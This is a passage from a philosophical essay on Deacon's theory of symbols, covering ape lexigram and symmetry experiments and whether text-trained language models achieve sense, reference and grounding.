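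They also describe Lyn's 2007 analysis of mistakes in ten years of vocabulary tests with Kanzi, another bonobo and a chimpanzee. The apes saw a picture or a lexigram, or heard an English word, and had to choose the matching lexigram. Their mistakes followed patterns. They confused foods with other foods and with the places where people kept them. When they heard the English word, they sometimes confused "orange" with "ball", so the word seems to have brought to mind what the object looked like. They also confused the lexigrams for "Jared" and "cherries", whose English names sound alike, even when they saw a lexigram instead of hearing a word.

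These mistakes are good evidence that a lexigram called up other things the animal knew about its object, but weaker evidence that the lexigram was a symbol in Deacon's sense. Ordinary association could link milk with cereal, or a food with its usual place, because the animal encounters them together. The dolphin's response comes closer to symbol use, since the animal used a sign from one task to answer a command in another, but it is a single case.

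Lyn and Christopher conclude that researchers should study the environments that bring out a capacity for meaning, and needn't look for the evolutionary pressures that produced it. This doesn't follow, because two species can share a capacity and still differ greatly in how much help they need to use it. Deacon's theory even requires apes to have some such capacity. If a brain like theirs could never cross the symbolic threshold, human ancestors could not have begun to use symbols, and the niche that Deacon thinks reshaped human brains would never have existed.

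In *Crossing the symbolic threshold*, Lumsden (2002) defends Deacon against the view that symbols are widespread among animals, but sees a problem in combining two of Deacon's assumptions. One is holism, on which a sign is a symbol only as part of a system. The other is realism, on which there is a definite fact about whether a creature has symbols. Together they make the threshold so sharp that it is hard to see how any creature first crossed it. Deacon is open to this objection because he insists that no symbol works until the whole set is in place.

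Lumsden's solution is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "mild realism". On this view, a creature has beliefs, or symbols, to the extent that describing it in those terms picks out a real pattern in its behavior. Such patterns can be partial, so there can be intermediate stages on the way to symbols, though the transition can still be difficult. This amendment seems right, and it fits the evidence from apes. It may be more useful to ask which relations among lexigrams Kanzi could use than whether he "really" had symbols. With this amendment, Deacon would have to accept that the difference between humans and apes is one of degree, though it could be a very large one.

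### Reversing a learned link

A person who learns that a sound names an object can usually go from the object back to the sound. Psychologists call this symmetry, and other animals often fail at it. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues describe an experiment by Chartier and Fagot in which baboons learned to pair shapes in one order with more than 80 percent accuracy. When the order was reversed, they scored 54 percent, and guessing would give 50. But an animal might understand the reversed pair without showing it, so van Kerkoerle and colleagues looked for signs of surprise in the brain.

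They showed 31 people and two macaque monkeys four pairs, each consisting of a pictured object and a nonsense word. In two pairs the picture came first, and in the other two the word did. After three days of short training sessions, the participants saw and heard further pairs in a brain scanner:

| Pair shown in the scanner | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Correct partners, learned order | 70% |
| Wrong partners, learned order | 10% |
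| Correct partners, reversed order | 10% |
| Wrong partners, reversed order | 10% |

A stronger brain response to wrong partners than to correct ones in the learned order would show that the brain had learned the pairs. The same difference in the reversed order would show that it had also reversed them. Correct and wrong partners were equally common in the reversed trials, so nobody could learn the reversed pairs during the test.

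The human brains responded to wrong partners in both orders, across a wide network in both hemispheres that included prefrontal and parietal areas. After three days, the monkeys showed no sign of having learned the pairs. After two more weeks, with about 960 presentations of each pair, wrong partners produced a stronger response in visual and auditory areas, but only in the learned order.

Spoken words may have been poorly suited to the monkeys, so a second experiment replaced them with abstract shapes like lexigrams and tied the objects to larger or smaller rewards. Three monkeys took part, one of them from the first experiment. This time they learned within three days, and their response spread to the prefrontal cortex, but it still appeared only in the learned order. The human participants again reversed the pairs. Afterwards they rated the reversed pairs as almost as familiar as the ones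 they had studied.

These people and these monkeys clearly differed, but it is harder to say how far the difference extends. The study had only four monkeys, and its statistics used scanning runs, not animals, as the units. The people had spent their lives with words and digits, although a 2019 study by Kabdebon and Dehaene-Lambertz found similar reversal in infants of about five months. Macaques are also more distant relatives of ours than chimpanzees are, but the chimpanzee Ai, who learned numerals and signs for colours and objects, needed training in both directions, at least at first. A sea lion and a beluga whale have reversed links spontaneously, and one baboon out of 20 may have done so in another study, so the ability may not be exclusively human.

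Van Kerkoerle and colleagues call reversibility a necessary property of symbols but not a sufficient one. Symbols in Deacon's sense require much more. The four labels in each set didn't form a system, so a person who learned them had learned four arbitrary indices, and reversing each link would not turn them into symbols. Deacon lists the tendency to treat associations as running both ways among the traits that may have evolved to support language. It would help a learner who has to understand words as well as produce them, and its absence would explain why the first lexigram-trained chimpanzees could request things that they couldn't name. A test for symbols in his sense would need labels that work together, like Sherman and Austin's verb and food keys.

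## Do language models trained on text have symbolic competence?

Language models learn from text which words go together, which can replace one another and which rule one another out. Deacon's definition of a symbol depends on these relations between tokens, and a current model has learned far more of them than any ape. Deacon still doesn't think a model means anything by the sentences it produces.

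### Deacon on language models

Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025), in *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, compare language models to DNA. DNA preserves patterns that have proved useful to cells, but it does not explicitly refer to the goal-directed processes those patterns serve. Similarly, a model preserves compressed patterns of human expression without the circumstances in which people produced them. Pourdavood and colleagues call these patterns "fossils" of meaningful activity. The relations among the words survive, but regain meaning only when people reinterpret them. The paper therefore treats models as a tool for self-reflection and for trying out ideas, not as a rival to human intelligence.

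Deacon makes a similar argument in interviews. In the Hunger for Wholeness podcast's *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*, he likens AI to the reflection that Narcissus mistook for another person. In The Trajectory podcast's *AI Is a "Deep Fake of Intelligence"* (8 May 2026), according to the show's summary, he argues that models are statistical products of human text that imitate language convincingly without wanting, knowing or caring about what is true.

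That summary conflates two arguments. One is that machines lack purposes. Roughly, Deacon thinks living things have purposes because they must keep themselves in existence, whereas a computer has nothing at stake. If he is right, this argument applies equally to a robot with cameras and hands, so it doesn't depend on how words refer.

Deacon also objects to treating symbols as conventional tokens mapped onto things, in a talk whose abstract is reproduced in Coble's *Recordings for N. Katherine Hayles and Terrence W. Deacon Event* (2023). He argues that people can refer to what is absent only because that ability grows out of icons and indices in practical situations. Rączaszek-Leonardi and Deacon had developed this idea in a 2018 conference paper, *Ungrounding symbols in language development*. The paper suggests that an infant's early communication is already tied to the world through gaze,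 gesture and shared routines, so researchers need to explain how signs become detached from those ties. Researchers usually ask the reverse question of how to attach meaningless symbols to the world. If the paper is right, a model trained on text would start in the wrong place, with symbols already detached from the world.

Deacon's argument about signs doesn't require a brain made of cells. In a 2012 chapter, he considers what language would look like if engineers built "symboling minds in silicon", and expects its structure to differ because the hardware would have different limits. He makes the remark in passing, but he treats such minds as possible.

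### The argument from the theory

Applied to a model trained only on text, Deacon's theory gives the following argument:

1. A sign is a symbol only if it has token-token relations with other signs.
2. Those relations give the sign sense. For a use of it to refer, there must also be an index, and the interpreter must be able to use that index.
3. Text supplies the relations among words, but not the things that the words are about.
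4. So a model trained only on text has sense without reference.

Models clearly have the relations that the first step requires. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains how models acquire these relations. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It predicts the next token, then adjusts its internal settings to make the actual next token more probable. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vectors reflect which words can replace one another as well as which can follow one another.

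The apes Sherman and Austin linked lexigrams to foods and drinks before they learned which lexigrams went together, and children learn many early words alongside the things they name. A text-trained model, like Elman's small network, has no links between words and objects to unlearn. The difficulty Deacon describes therefore seems to come from learning to link words to things first, rather than from symbol systems in general.

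This raises a difficulty for Deacon's theory, which holds that symbolic interpretation comes only after iconic and indexical interpretation. Either the relations in a model are not symbolic, or this order describes how animals learn and is not a condition on having symbols. Deacon calls the relations fossils, which suggests that he would choose the first answer. But then belonging to a system is not enough to make something a symbol, and he must also require that the interpreter came to use the system in a certain way. That would weaken his best reply to Sonesson, which was to define symbols by their system alone.

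### Does an interpreter need its own indices?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a version of this question in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and each unknown word leads to more unknown words. Harnad called the problem of escaping this circle the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

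| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word or internal state to |
|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself, such as a dog |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptions and movements, such as the sight of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation understands by the word |
| Epistemic | Stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs |

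"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. Relational grounding is close to what Deacon calls sense, so the paper agrees with him up to this point, but it disagrees with him about what reference requires.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories of mental content in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state acquired this role through selection or learning. Certain neurons in the visual cortex, for instance, evolved to respond to edges. If one fires when there is no edge, that is an error because of what the neuron evolved to do. Correlation alone can't explain why it is an error. These theories don't require the system to see or touch what it represents.

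Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models can refer to things in the world, especially after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kinds they prefer. Suppose the raters prefer true answers about cities. Training then strengthens certain internal states because they match the facts about cities, which gives those states a function they can fail to perform. This argument depends on the raters being able to check the answers. If they can't, they may reward an answer that merely sounds right, and training then gives the states the function of producing persuasive answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to reference and don't say that models understand language or have any conception of truth.

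Harnad remains unconvinced because, he argues in *Language writ large* (2025), models like ChatGPT lack the direct sensory connection between words and their referents. People can learn most of their vocabulary from definitions, but only after they have learned some words by interacting with the things those words refer to. The grounding that a model gets from text depends on the grounding people have already acquired this way.

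Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that models borrow their grounding, and conclude that they circumvent the problem without solving it. They draw a diagram of two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. In one, the person consults and interprets reliable content. In the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. A separate arrow connects people, but not models, directly to the world through experience. Floridi and colleagues say the diagram formally shows that a model has no access to the world, but they assumed this when they left out the arrow for models. Their argument therefore depends on their reasons for leaving it out.

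Their main reason is that models track the world only through what people have written about it. But people also often refer to things they know only through writing. Deacon says in the Hunger for Wholeness interview that he knows what Socrates was thinking because somebody wrote it down. His theory also allows one index to lead to another, and a chain of many writers connects a model's use of "Socrates" to the man.

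Deacon's best response is that a chain of indices works only for an interpreter who can follow it. Someone reading about Socrates has met other people and seen what names are for. A text-only model has never encountered a word together with its object, so it has no such experience to extend. This makes Harnad's objection more precise and is a good reason to accept the second step, but it doesn't justify demanding a separate index for every word. Floridi and colleagues cite Dove (2024), who argues that human word knowledge is only partly grounded in the senses and also depends on learning from language. Deacon treats the human ability to represent things in an ungrounded way as both a gift and a problem in another Hunger for Wholeness episode, *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon*.

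### What text contains besides words

The third step is weaker than it looks, because the way people use words partly mirrors the way things are arranged. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments by Patel and Pavlick (2022) on GPT-3, a model trained only on text. The researchers showed it a few small grids of typed characters, each with the correct word for a position, such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could then apply related words that were not in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the grids. In a similar test, they gave it some colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours, and it did well at producing codes for other names.

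In Deacon's terms, the model's vectors contain something like an icon, because their arrangement resembles the arrangement of colours or directions. A few examples were enough to tie this arrangement to the task. But the examples had to come from outside the model, and they were also text, with colours given as numerical codes. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many coherent networks of representations are possible, so we can't tell from coherence which one fits our world.

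Training also discards many of the links between the original text and what it pointed to. When a letter says "it is raining here", its date and address tie the words to a place and a day. A model learns how "here" is used in millions of sentences, but most of those ties disappear. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that compression in general preserves recurring statistical structure, but indexical relations no longer point to the particular evidence they came from. This supports the description of models as fossils.

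A prompt can restore some of the missing pointing. *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (2025) applies Peirce's classification to the instructions users give models, and notes that a prompt can contain words such as "this" that point to material in its context. If a user pastes in a contract and asks whether "this clause" permits subletting, the clause is present in the model's input. A correct answer about it has both things Symbol(index) requires, a description and something present for it to describe. The clause is a particular thing, even though it consists of words. The conclusion that a text-trained model has no reference at all is therefore too strong, though it holds better for things outside the text, such as the flat the tenant wants to sublet.

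### Images and tools

Many current models also take in images and use tools, for example to search the web or run programs. Floridi and colleagues think this changes little. An image file is a representation that people made with a device, so a model that links "Paris" to photographs of Paris has learned a relation between two kinds of representation.

As an argument about signs, this is too broad. A photograph is an index in the same sense as a thermometer reading, because light from the scene causes it. The argument would also apply to people, who depend on signals from the eye. Floridi and colleagues reply that a camera doesn't give a model the continuous bodily experience that people have. That may be true, but Deacon thinks every animal with a nervous system can use indices, whether or not its experience resembles ours.

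Coelho Mollo and Millière give a better reason for caution. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do throughout their lives, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect words to sights and movements in great detail, but it would have only recordings of other people's interactions with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images are not sufficient for reference, though they accept that such recordings contain far more information about the world than text does.

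Wu and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Floridi and colleagues discuss, tested whether models use this kind of information. A matching scene or caption made the corresponding word more predictable than word co-occurrence would explain. The researchers traced the effect to particular components, and when they disabled some of these, predictions got worse. Floridi and colleagues consider this a more complicated form of circumvention. But the models seem to do at least as much as the rat that Deacon credits with using a bell as an index. They don't use images exactly as people do, though. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), also cited by Floridi and colleagues, found that models picked up on some features of pictures but differed from people on what objects can be used for.

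Unlike recordings, tools let a model act and observe the result. When a model changes a program and runs it, any error message it receives is caused by that program at that moment. If the message contradicts the model's prediction, the model can change the program again. This resembles the villagers going to the hillside to look for the wolf. The third step is false for such a system, because it gets more than relations among words. Deacon could still deny that the system means anything, but he would have to show that it fails to connect these indices with its words, or rely on his separate argument about purposes.

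### The reversal curse

Language models can learn a fact in one direction and fail to reverse it, which counts against their having learned a system of relations. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave models extra training on invented facts, such as that a woman named Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". Some facts always appeared with the name first and others with the description first, in 30 different wordings each. When the description had come first in training, a version of GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 97 percent of the time, but could almost never supply the description from the name. When the name had come first, it supplied the description from the name 50 percent of the time and never supplied the name from the description.

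Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. This result is harder to interpret than the one with invented facts, which rules out uneven training text as an explanation. Text mentions celebrities' parents mostly in connection with their children, and researchers outside OpenAI can't check what GPT-4 was trained on.

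This failure resembles the one that van Kerkoerle and colleagues found in macaques, but the models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt. They had learned how "directed" and "director" relate, and could use that relation when both names were in the prompt. They couldn't retrieve a fact from training when cued with the part that came second in training. People have a milder form of the same problem. For example, they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

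Later researchers have reduced the problem by changing the training. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and text with the order of its words or phrases reversed. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) had a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt, then added those inferences to the training material. Both methods help by adding the missing direction to the training text. Ordinary next-word training on a fact in one order still doesn't guarantee that a model learns it in the other.

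The curse therefore counts against the idea that a model stores each fact as a link it can follow both ways. It counts much less against token-token relations, which concern how words combine and replace one another. Since the models had to go from words to words in both directions, the results can't show whether any of the words refer to anything.

### A disproof in geometry

Deacon thinks that mathematics might qualify as a language, so AI mathematics is relevant evidence. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*, staying below *n*<sup>1+ε</sup>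 for any positive ε once *n* is large enough. The disproof means that, for some fixed positive ε, arbitrarily large sets of points can exceed this limit.

The model can't have copied this result, because nobody had proved it before. It had to combine known terms in a new argument while preserving each term's relations to the others. Sherman and Austin showed a small version of this ability when they labelled new foods correctly. If symbolic competence means the ability to use signs according to their place in a system, this result is close to the best evidence we could have that the model has it.

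The result is also awkward for Floridi and colleagues' definition of hallucination. They count a model's answer as sound only if a suitably idealised person could draw its claims from reliable content, and otherwise as a hallucination. They write this condition as P<sub>AI</sub>(h) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(h), where *h* is the situation of the person asking. No existing content stated that Erdős was wrong, so the definition makes a correct proof a hallucination unless the idealised person can also work out what no real person had.

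The proof shows much less about reference. Nobody can point to a geometric point, because it has no width. A mathematician writes "let *P* be a set of *n* points" and afterwards refers to the set by its letter. Deacon allows earlier text to ground later text if the earlier text is grounded, but it is unclear how that condition applies to pure mathematics. If the mathematician's letter refers to a set of points, it is hard to see why the model's letter doesn't. If neither refers, mathematicians manage with sense alone. Claims about a particular wolf or flat are different, because their truth depends on something that no proof can supply.
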